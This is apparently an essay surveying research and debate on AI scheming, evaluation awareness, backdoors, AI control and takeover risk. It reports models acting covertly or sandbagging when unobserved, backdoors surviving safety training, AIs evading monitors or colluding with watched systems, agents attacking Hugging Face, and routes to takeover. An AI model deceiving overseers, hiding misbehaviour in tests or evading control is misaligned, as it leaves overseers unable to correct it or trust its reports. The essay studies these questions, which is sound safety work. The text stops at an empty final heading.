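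A falling rate of misbehaviour may mean that a model has better motives or that it has become better at concealment. This doesn't show that concealment is common. Training may more easily produce a model that always complies, since that requires no judgement about who is watching, and researchers might be able to tell the two kinds of model apart by examining their internals. But *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that tests in which a model seems to be alone can't settle the question, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can amplify a tendency to behave differently under oversight.

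Barak's co-author on the scheming paper thinks companies are already in a cycle that makes this worse. A company sees a fault but invests too little in understanding it. Once the fault gets in the way of using the model, the company patches the model, which reduces the fault without removing it. The model is then usable, but its remaining misalignment is harder to detect, and the company builds a stronger model. Kokotajlo similarly told Barak that successive models would probably improve on the kinds of misalignment that tests can catch, while other kinds might be getting worse.

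It is also unclear how broadly penalizing a behavior changes a model. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* describes a possible result in which training stops a model from cheating in the training examples and very similar cases, but leaves its general attitude to cheating unchanged. Redwood Research considers this an open question, and an important one for developers who catch a model doing something suspicious but lack the evidence to shut it down.

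Barak and his co-author worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a paper published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AIs for scheming. The researchers trained two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, in 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it earlier, though they still found misbehaviour when they probed further.

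This is about a thirtyfold reduction in conditions unlike those in training, which is good evidence that a correction can extend beyond the cases it was built on. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They acted covertly less often when the researchers increased this awareness, and more often when the researchers reduced it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising tests. In one training run, the rate at which a model showed such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

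That much awareness of being tested would explain little of the improvement by itself. Suppose a model acts covertly 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If the share of cases in which it suspects a test rises from 2% to 20.6%, its measured rate of covert action falls only from 9.8% to 7.9%. For the rate to fall from 13% to 0.4% without any change in motives, a model that suspected nothing at first would have to end up suspecting a test about 97% of the time. Either the training changed how these models behave, at least in tests like these, or they recognised many more tests than they mentioned.

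### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave out such suspicions. It could still infer from the prompt that it was in a test nearly as well as the original model could. Because the training was designed to produce this combination, the result doesn't show how often it arises by accident.

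*Training Natural Schemers* gives a reason not to rely on what models write. On one outside benchmark, the original model and a comparison model wrote that they might be in a test in 6–23% of episodes, while the models trained to be schemers did so in 0–1%. Someone who trusted models that didn't mention being tested would therefore have trusted the schemers over the others.

Researchers can also look inside a model for awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that all of them internally distinguish tests from ordinary use, though this distinction does not necessarily affect their behavior.

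If models' awareness of being tested grows with capability, tests become less reliable just as more depends on them. The evidence for such growth is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites earlier research suggesting that awareness increases with model size. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no regular increase across 11 models from three families. In two of the families, the strongest internal signal of awareness rose and fell irregularly with size, or was weaker in larger models.

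How models recognise tests may also change as they get larger. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that smaller models react to the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reason about the situation it describes. A developer who learned from small models to disguise a test's format might therefore fool larger models less often. All the models studied were small by current standards, so the shift may not continue in the same way.

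### Corrections tried on larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. Teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. The agents could propose a training method, try it for about half an hour on one chip, see its score and try again. For every fault, the leading method improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

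Agents usually had to improve a model's scores on three to five different tests at once, which seems to have been important because the gains didn't generalise when they worked on only one. This suggests that developers should test a fix in several different ways before relying on it in a larger model.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in automated audits of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is a small working example of one step in the chain MacAskill hopes for. But Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

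This study's approach depends on faults being measurable. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no test, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one, and that these could still become dangerous in a stronger successor. Without a test, the agents would have no test result to improve. The researchers also didn't check whether the gains survived extensive further training on other tasks.

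Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how the effort needed for a correction grows with the size of the model. If *N* is the model's size, he writes the effort for a given fault as

*B* = *aN*^α,

where *a* sets the starting level and α determines how fast effort grows. If developers' resources grow in proportion to size, an α below 1 means that alignment takes a shrinking share of them, and an α above 1 means that it takes a growing share.

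Canale measured this on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For false answers, α was −0.05, so a model ten times as large needed about 11% less effort. For risky attitudes that models expressed when asked, α was 0.48, so a model ten times as large needed about three times the effort. For flattery, α was 0.89, which is too close to 1 to support a clear conclusion. These figures are hopeful, but for false answers and risky attitudes, effort grew faster with size among the larger models. Canale makes no claim about the strongest current AIs.

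His mathematics also explains why small models can be a poor guide to larger ones. Suppose that, for a model of size *N*, correcting one common fault takes 100 × *N*^0.5 units of effort and correcting a rarer one takes *N*^1.5. The total is 101 at size 1, almost all of it for the common fault, and about 348 at size 10. Someone who assumed the same proportional growth for each further tenfold increase in size would predict about 4,100 at size 1,000. The actual total is about 34,800, because the rarer fault accounts for most of the effort at that size.

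One of Canale's tests comes closer to the problem of scheming. He planted a backdoor in the models, a bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Training that used the trigger removed the backdoor quickly, but general safety training without it failed at four of the five model sizes. If the trigger for an AI's rebellion is a real chance to win, developers may be unable to give it such a chance in training, even if they know that is the trigger.

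Some methods that corrected misbehavior in smaller models have made it worse in a larger one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model on its own answers. They reduced cheating for reward in 58% of runs on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion, they reduced it in none, and cheating rose by 23% on average. The same methods did better at 70 billion against a different fault, which they reduced in every run. There were only ten runs for each fault at the larger size, but they are enough to show that a method that reduces a fault at one size may increase it at another.

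A fault can also be almost invisible in small models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that start to behave badly in unrelated ways after being trained to write insecure code. Larger models generally behaved worse after this training (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models), but the pattern came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters. The smallest barely changed, and an earlier study of models up to 32 billion had found no significant trend. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found a steadier increase with size. When models were repeatedly trained on their own output, their compliance with harmful requests rose more in larger models. This is worrying for any plan in which each AI trains the next.

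These studies support Barak's view that people can detect problems that grow with scale, since the researchers detected them. They also support his critics, because several of the problems would have been hard to predict from smaller models. None of the models could have taken over, so the studies don't show how well corrections work on an AI that could.

### What would change people's minds

Barak asked whether any evidence from current AIs would change Yudkowsky's expectations. Another reader gave the clearest answer. Current plans would seem more plausible to that reader if models almost never made alignment mistakes they were able to avoid, such as lying in their reasoning, refusing a proper request, deleting a user's whole codebase or triggering a psychosis, or if researchers could fully explain how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, works. The reader's overall view probably still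 wouldn't change. Another participant said that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for very good insight into AIs' internals, good governance, and AIs that accept correction even on hard tasks.

Barak said he could move towards their position if AIs crossed some threshold and began to behave in a completely strategic way, or if somebody found a way to reach any level of intelligence without more computing power.

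Two of these tests share a weakness. The pessimistic reader wants to see almost perfect behaviour, but a completely strategic AI would behave that way too.

Testing predictions might persuade both sides more. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which new or rare faults the next generation of AI will have, using only what people know about the current one, and checking the method against past generations. If forecasters correctly predicted several times in a row which corrections would stop working in an AI ten times larger, Barak's critics would have less reason to say that nobody understands how AIs change as they grow. If forecasters kept missing serious faults, Barak would have less reason to trust that lessons from one generation will protect people from the next.

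## Whether control fails as capabilities rise

If corrections to an AI's motives may not last into the next generation, people need safeguards that work whatever the AI wants. These safeguards must also keep working as AIs become more capable, and critics doubt that they can for long enough to be useful.

### Strategies that people could not have devised

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith says the central difficulty is that an advanced AI might use superhuman strategies. These are ways of seeking power that people could not have thought of, or would not recognise as harmful while the AI was carrying them out. People can't block a plan in advance if they can't imagine it, and they have no reason to interrupt one that looks harmless.

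Even a defender as skilled as the attacker can be at a disadvantage. Carlsmith imagines two equally good robbers, one protecting a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The defender may see more ways to steal it than he can block, most of which look innocent until it is too late. A better thief would also know ways the defender had never thought of.

Checking everything an AI does may cost too much, and checking a sample can miss what matters. An auditor who looks at one payment in a thousand has about a 0.5% chance of catching any part of a theft spread over five payments. Checks can also come too late, and stopping an AI may be dangerous. A country at war could switch off AI-run forces that were turning against it, but the enemy might then invade.

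Carlsmith thinks restraining a superintelligence would take superhuman work, both to foresee its strategies and to recognise them in progress. Weaker or more specialised AIs that people have reason to trust might be able to do this work. If all the capable helpers are AIs that people don't trust, he considers the attempt "extremely dicey". The helpers might side with the AI they are supposed to watch, and people would struggle to notice because they can't do the work themselves.

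This is a serious objection to controlling a superintelligence, but control's advocates mainly want to use it on earlier AIs, whose strategies people have a better chance of recognising. Carlsmith calls this one of humanity's most promising paths. But he warns that an AI's abilities will probably be uneven. An AI that is no better than a good human researcher at designing experiments might be far better than any human at hacking.

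### Making cooperation worth more to the AI

People can also give an AI less reason to rebel by offering it more for cooperating. Safeguards and rewards work better together. An AI with a 95% chance of taking over might cooperate only if offered something nearly as good as ruling the world, but if safeguards cut that chance to 60%, a much smaller offer could be enough.

This is why Carlsmith is most hopeful about rewarding weaker AIs. People may not know what such an AI wants, but they could offer things that are useful for almost any aim, such as computing power or a say in what happens to its future copies. They could also store the AI and promise to reward it once they have better tools for understanding its motives. An AI that had claimed to want only to help its users might do something very strange with free computing time, and its developers would then learn a great deal about its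 motives.

The reward has to make cooperation more attractive than rebellion, though people may be unable to tell which AIs are cooperating. Carlsmith points out that even a benefit given to every AI could make cooperation more attractive. Legal rights, for example, are valuable to an AI while humans still govern, but worth little to one that has overthrown the legal system. People could also reward an AI for information they can check, such as evidence that another AI is plotting.

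The AI also has to believe the offer. A company can easily keep a promise about how it will treat an AI next week, but it can't guarantee much about the world in 30 years. A capable AI should be good at recognising a sincere offer, but developers often deceive AIs in tests, and some people have promised AIs payments they never meant to make. Carlsmith suggests setting up a communication channel that nobody ever uses to lie to AIs.

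The biggest problem with rewarding AIs may be how much humanity would have to offer, because the motives most likely to lead to a takeover attempt are also the hardest to satisfy, and AIs planning a takeover could try to offer another AI more for its help. Rewards could still help if an AI had mixed motives and some were easy to satisfy.

Carlsmith concludes that people should rely on controlling AIs' options only temporarily, and should use early AIs' help to develop a mature science of AI motives well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

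### Whether progress will outrun preparation

How long people have for this depends on how quickly AI improves. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this has been doubling roughly every four months, or growing eightfold each year. At that rate, if AI can do a day's work this year, it will be able to do more than a week's work next year.

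The pace at which AI time horizons grow gives some idea of how long people might have before control fails, although a longer time horizon does not mean that an AI is equally better at defeating safeguards. Suppose six doublings separate the first AI that is very useful for safety research from the first that nobody can control. If each doubling took four months, people would have two years between the two. If the first took four months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, they would have about 15 months.

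People disagree about whether the doubling time will get shorter. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Three months earlier, his company had said that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without help, had not arrived and was not inevitable.

A more exact account of when progress would feed on itself comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, usually by using up the easy ones, and they make AIs more capable, which helps with the search. In a simplified version of their model,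 progress accelerates by itself if

*s* + *c* × *r* > 1.

Here *s* is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms directly changes the rate of new improvements, *c* is the percentage by which it raises AI capability, and *r* is the percentage by which 1% more capability speeds up new improvements. Growth accelerates only if *s* + *c* × *r* exceeds 1, because once algorithms are 1% better, researchers must add 1% more each month to keep the same percentage growth. If *s* and *c* are both 0.5 and *r* is 0.6, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. If AIs become twice as helpful to research, *r* rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

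To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain multiplies productivity by about 2.4, and a 15% gain by about four. They add that the gain has been increasing, so it could pass the threshold in the near future.

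This conflicts less with Amodei's statement than it seems to, because AIs can already be speeding up AI research even if the effect is too weak to sustain itself. The estimate is also uncertain. In a research note for METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Others expect much less. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding more AIs and chips to a problem produces more waste and repetition. Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) finds no improvement in OpenAI's models on the company's real research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues list possible bottlenecks, including human judgement, good data, and computing power for experiments.

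Even without further acceleration, governments may be too slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. AIs that speed up capability research tenfold might also speed up safety research tenfold, but they can't do the same for elections or treaty negotiations. Faster progress is therefore most harmful to plans that depend on them.

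In an online debate about how quickly AI would pass the human level, one defender of control argued that three years with roughly human-level AIs would make a takeover about three times less likely. The defender reasoned that people would have those AIs to help with research and guard stronger ones, and that everyone would see that AI was extremely important.

Much depends on whether AIs become willing to rebel before they are able to. If they become able long before they are willing, people will have very capable AIs that don't want to attack them and can help with alignment. If they become willing long before they are able, people can study the problem in weak AIs and test corrections, though these might not last. Fast progress makes it more likely that AIs become willing and able at about the same time, leaving no time to benefit from either kind of gap.

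A critic in the same debate said all the hopeful stories about this period seemed wild and their failures were probably correlated. If the plans all depend on the same doubtful assumption, having several of them adds little safety. Another participant replied that he thought it 60% likely that AIs would not scheme until some time after they surpassed the best human experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35% chance that this would happen and that people would also successfully hand alignment work to those AIs.

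### Guarding against the wrong failure

Control could work throughout such a period and still leave people with a bad plan for the stronger AIs that follow. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) argues that scheming by the first very useful AIs is a small part of the danger. He expects a later, stronger AI to kill people after earlier AIs have convinced them they can align it.

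In the story Wentworth considers typical, a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI isn't scheming, but it produces what he calls "slop", research that looks right and is wrong. The company cannot test the answer by building a superintelligence without risking everyone's life, so it trusts the answer and goes ahead. In another version, the AI flatters the researchers by finding clever arguments for ideas they already like. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, it may write something reassuring because that is easier than solving the problem. A check for scheming would correctly find none, so it would not reveal the flawed research.

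A reader asked how this could happen if the same AIs were making real discoveries in physics and biology. Wentworth answered that people can check a surprising prediction in physics much more easily than a plan for aligning a superintelligence. People make predictable mistakes when they judge work they can't properly check, and training then rewards AIs for producing work that fits those mistakes. If most experts in a field believe something false, an AI trained on their approval may repeat it even when it has enough information to conclude otherwise.

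Wentworth considers 2–20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early AIs scheme successfully, but he thinks most of the risk lies elsewhere. Another reader illustrated the argument with invented numbers. Suppose early AIs have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and later ones have a 99% chance if the early ones don't. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk, the chance of survival rises only to 0.95%. If the same money spent on alignment cuts the later risk to 98%, the chance of survival doubles to 1.8%.

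But the value of control depends on the later risk. If that risk is 50% instead of 99%, halving the early risk raises humanity's chance of survival from 45% to 47.5%, a gain 50 times larger than at 99%. Control therefore looks more valuable to an optimist about superintelligence than to a pessimist, who thinks the world it protects will probably be lost later anyway. The reader who proposed the original numbers still thought both kinds of research were worth funding.

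Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had described control's main limitations fairly, but had not shown that control deserved less than about 20% of the effort on safety research. He counts getting useful research out of schemers as part of control, and thinks that wrong research would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were also scheming. This seems right, because another AI may catch an honest AI's mistakes, but a schemer would choose ones that are hard to catch. Other defenders say that early AIs only have to build successors at least as trustworthy as people, which should be easier than solving the alignment of superintelligence.

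Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but never debated it. He expects scheming in early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris doesn't. Even if Shlegeris is right about scheming, a company can't use control alone to determine whether an honest AI's research is correct.

### Whether delay makes the eventual failure worse

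Some critics think that safety measures could do harm. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now than to let her die later. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

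1. A safety failure will happen. (The philosophers count an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to safety in general, because sterilising a scalpel, for instance, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

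A defender of control can reject the first premise, because control only has to last until people can build AIs they have good reason to trust, or agree to stop AI development. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve quickly enough for this. They argue that safety always depends on fallible people and institutions, and that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, danger would sometimes be ahead.

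These are good reasons to think that the risk will never be zero, but that doesn't make failure certain. A yearly risk that never fell would make failure certain eventually, but if the risk kept halving, failure might never happen. Defenders of control still have to explain why the risk would fall so fast, and the most likely explanation is that people eventually stop relying on control and have AIs with safe motives instead.

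The third premise is also open to doubt. Some control measures work like a friend who sees the climber slip and calls her down, rather than like chalk. If people catch an AI scheming and stop development, they never reach the more dangerous capabilities. But if a company uses its safeguards as a reason to build and sell stronger AIs, those safeguards work like chalk. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, fears that much alignment work has this effect and speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give, so even an obedient one could be disastrous.

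The argument also judges safety measures by the size of the first failure, which can be misleading. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but it also saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should save the village, but add that the choice would be less clear if its destruction might lead the town to improve its security.

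Jan Kulveit's *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) applies a similar idea to warning shots, though he offers it as a guess rather than an airtight argument. Society already resists takeovers in many ways; overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, is hard. Kulveit therefore thinks that in most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, society would have stopped it anyway, after enough public damage to make people take the danger seriously. With control, a company might stop the AI quietly and announce that its safety systems had worked as designed. People would then see only minor incidents that didn't alarm them until a catastrophe they could not survive. He notes that in aviation, governments acted effectively only after people had died, even when experts already knew about the problems.

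Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the worst ones, so people feel safe and build more houses by the river. Suppose a village has ten houses and no dam. Over 50 years, ten small floods destroy two houses each, which are rebuilt, and then one great flood destroys all ten, for a total of 30. With a dam, only the great flood destroys houses. The village loses 100 houses if it has grown to 100 by then, but only 20 if it has grown to 20, which is fewer than it would have lost without the dam. Kulveit's conclusion therefore depends on how much people relax when they feel protected.

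A critic replied that an AI seriously trying to gain power would mostly avoid public damage. It might, for example, secretly sabotage a company's research. Only the company could catch it in time, because outsiders would not notice until it was too late. The critic also asked whether Kulveit would want companies to release very capable AIs for anyone to run, since this would produce more warnings, but thought such releases would lead to too many deaths. Kulveit told another reader that he was not asking anyone to create warning shots on purpose.

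They also disagree about who needs to see the evidence. The critic thinks a company can learn a lot from catching its own AI, whereas Kulveit wants the public to know and doubts that a company would shut down because of what it caught. The attack on Hugging Face gives both some support. It became a public warning because it harmed another company, and the monitoring OpenAI now uses might have stopped it before anyone outside OpenAI heard of it. But agents had been misbehaving inside OpenAI for weeks without any public reaction, as the critic would expect. Governments could try to have attacks stopped and still warn the public by requiring companies to report serious attempts that their safeguards stop, though people might be less alarmed by an attack that was stopped.

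### Safeguards that companies do not use

Control protects nobody if companies don't apply it. Redwood Research said in its original proposal that companies can control the first very useful AIs without any fundamental research breakthroughs. If so, the main obstacles are cost and willingness. Carlsmith thinks that enough computing power could largely solve the shortage of oversight, but acknowledges that a company that closely monitored everything might fall behind its competitors. For its new system, OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. At that rate, a rival with the same chips could do 20% more work by not monitoring.

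One company that doesn't use control can undo much of what the others achieve by using it. Suppose five companies have equally capable AIs, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it uses control and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the risks are independent and all five use control, the total risk is about 5%. If only four do, the total risk is about 13.5%.

Companies that want to apply control may also find it getting harder. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its earlier models.

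Anthropic's own staff have raised doubts about controlling superintelligence. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September 2026, accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and, in Axios's paraphrase, said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment.

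A company can have good safeguards for this year's model and no plan for a superintelligence, so Hubinger's remark doesn't show that control fails on present AIs. Advocates of control hope that AIs like this year's will help produce such a plan. But a company without one has no clear way to tell when it is ready to build something stronger, and it may then decide based on what its competitors are doing.

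### How early the limit comes

Everyone in this dispute accepts that control has a limit, although Shlegeris thinks it could still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" AIs. Control can still be enough if people can finish what they have to do before reaching that limit, so critics need to show that people can't finish in time.

People hope to use much weaker AIs first, so the claim that a superintelligence could defeat any safeguard is little evidence that control would fail too early. Better evidence would be a scheming AI that escaped careful safeguards before it was capable enough to help much with safety research, or a series of controlled AIs whose alignment research impressed experts at first but later turned out to be wrong. If controlled AIs instead made alignment progress that people could confirm, and made it faster than companies built stronger AIs, control might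 last long enough.

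## Whether the point exists and could be recognised

How long control has to last depends on when an AI first becomes able to kill or disempower everyone. Some researchers doubt that any AI could kill everyone. Others think humanity could lose control without any AI gaining that ability, or that the ability would develop too gradually for anyone to say when it arrived.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

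Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They counted an attempt as a failure if anyone survived. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one.

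Vermeer's team took three dangers that many people already consider existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and assessed whether an AI could use any of them to kill everyone. They concluded that this would be very hard but not impossible. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He adds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

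The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help it and hid its actions for long enough, and kept going once there were no people to support it. Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

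The first of these requirements is a motive, and only the other three concern the ability to take over. A person could supply the motive, and perhaps much of the planning, so an AI with no aims of its own might still be dangerous if a malicious person used it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three known dangers, and that its researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. The Observatory also thinks RAND's standard, killing everyone, is too demanding, because conquerors seldom do that. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI that had taken control could kill the survivors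 later, by any means and over any length of time.

The Dutch example understates what a takeover requires, because the bombing came during an invasion by a large army. The Netherlands also regained its freedom five years later, after other countries had defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, no outside power would be left to defeat it. One reader complained that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. That is a fair defence of RAND, but its finding is then of little use for judging the danger of disempowerment. An AI that still needed people to run power stations would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but not to leave them in charge.

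The difference also affects experts' estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put his at around 20%, while Amodei has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Some people mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Someone who saw a 20% chance of AI taking power, and a one-in-four chance that it would then kill everyone, could honestly give a p(doom) of either 20% or 5%.

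### What current systems lack

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, finds that current AI systems show early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but not at a level that would make this possible. An AI would have to avoid oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from taking countermeasures, and it would have to combine these abilities over a long period in the real world. Researchers had mostly seen simple versions of them one at a time, in laboratories, and the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles.

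Experts disagree about which combination of abilities would let AI kill everyone, so it is easier to say that today's systems fall short than to say by how much.

The attack on Hugging Face came five months later and weakens some of this evidence. The agents sustained a large joint effort for days and adapted as they went. But they made little attempt to hide from people, and nothing suggests that they could have kept going once OpenAI moved to stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which appeared in August, repeats that current abilities are insufficient for a loss of control, although it describes growing evidence for all the relevant abilities. It cites the Safety Report for this judgement, so it adds little independent support.

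### When it becomes too late

People may lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover long before one happens. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the *point of no return*, when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. He thinks this could come years before familiar milestones such as the world economy doubling in four years.

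In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a company has a superhuman AI safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Those AIs might take years to conquer the world, but the outcome is already settled. In another example, weaker AIs are making so much money that politicians will not slow development or keep AIs out of powerful positions. In a third, AIs that are good at little except persuasion have made politics so tribal that no government can take the risk seriously.

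The political examples are less final than the technical one. Voters and governments sometimes change their minds after a shock, and one group of campaigners can lose its influence while others keep theirs. Kokotajlo acknowledges that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

Each remedy may also have its own point of no return, depending on how long it takes. Suppose an AI able to take over will arrive in January 2032. A treaty that takes four years to negotiate and enforce must be under way by January 2028, while a company that needs only a month to shut down its training could wait until December 2031. People would lose their slowest options first, perhaps without noticing, because the faster ones would still seem available. They couldn't work out any of these dates without knowing when the AI would arrive.

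### Losing control without a takeover

Every kind of takeover ability Carlsmith describes involves AIs that seek power. One of his readers objected that humans could lose meaningful control without any AI, or group of AIs, being able to take it. Companies and governments that let AIs make more decisions might do better than those that insist on human judgement, so competition would favour handing over control. AIs might gain the ability to take over only later, as a result of this handover.

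The reader would therefore define a critical try more broadly, as starting a new process that has a serious chance of going badly, in which case people would be unlikely to stop it and disaster would become much more likely. The definition applies whether people can't stop the process or merely won't. Greatly speeding up research with obedient AI assistants might qualify, because each assistant could do what its user wanted while nobody controlled the combined result. The reader also asked whether anyone has such control today. If no one does, the problem may be that humanity fails to gain control, rather than that it loses control.

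Official definitions of "loss of control" differ on how severe the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A single escaped model that nobody could switch off would meet this definition, even if it did little harm. The 2026 Safety Report reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AIs undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people come to rely too heavily on AIs. Its main discussion covers only the active kind.

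Studies have found some evidence of the habits that could lead to passive loss. The Safety Report describes a study of clinicians who started using AI to find tumours. Three months later, they were about 6% worse at finding them without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These are small effects in narrow tasks. The Safety Report calls it highly speculative that they could add up to a breakdown of whole institutions.

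The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops the idea of a gradual catastrophe further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Under what she calls the *decisive* hypothesis, AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's future. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

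Her illustration is set in 2040. False AI-generated material has spoiled public debate, insecure household devices let criminals attack essential services, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For instance, people who no longer trust any news source will find it harder to agree on how to respond to an attack or a recession.

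Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than its resilience, which starts at 100 and falls by six a year. After nine years, resilience would be 46 and a shock of 40 would do no lasting damage, but after eleven it would be 34 and the same shock would destroy the society. The decline would have made the shock fatal, though historians might blame the shock. If people restored resilience as fast as it fell, a shock of 40 would never be fatal.

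Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment and doesn't show how likely such a collapse is. RAND's work on survival suggests that even a terrible collapse might leave enough people to rebuild, and a slow decline gives people time to make repairs. But Kasirzadeh's distinction matters for alignment, because AIs that never seek power could still contribute to a collapse, so ensuring that no AI tries to take over would not be enough to prevent one.

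### A rising chance of success

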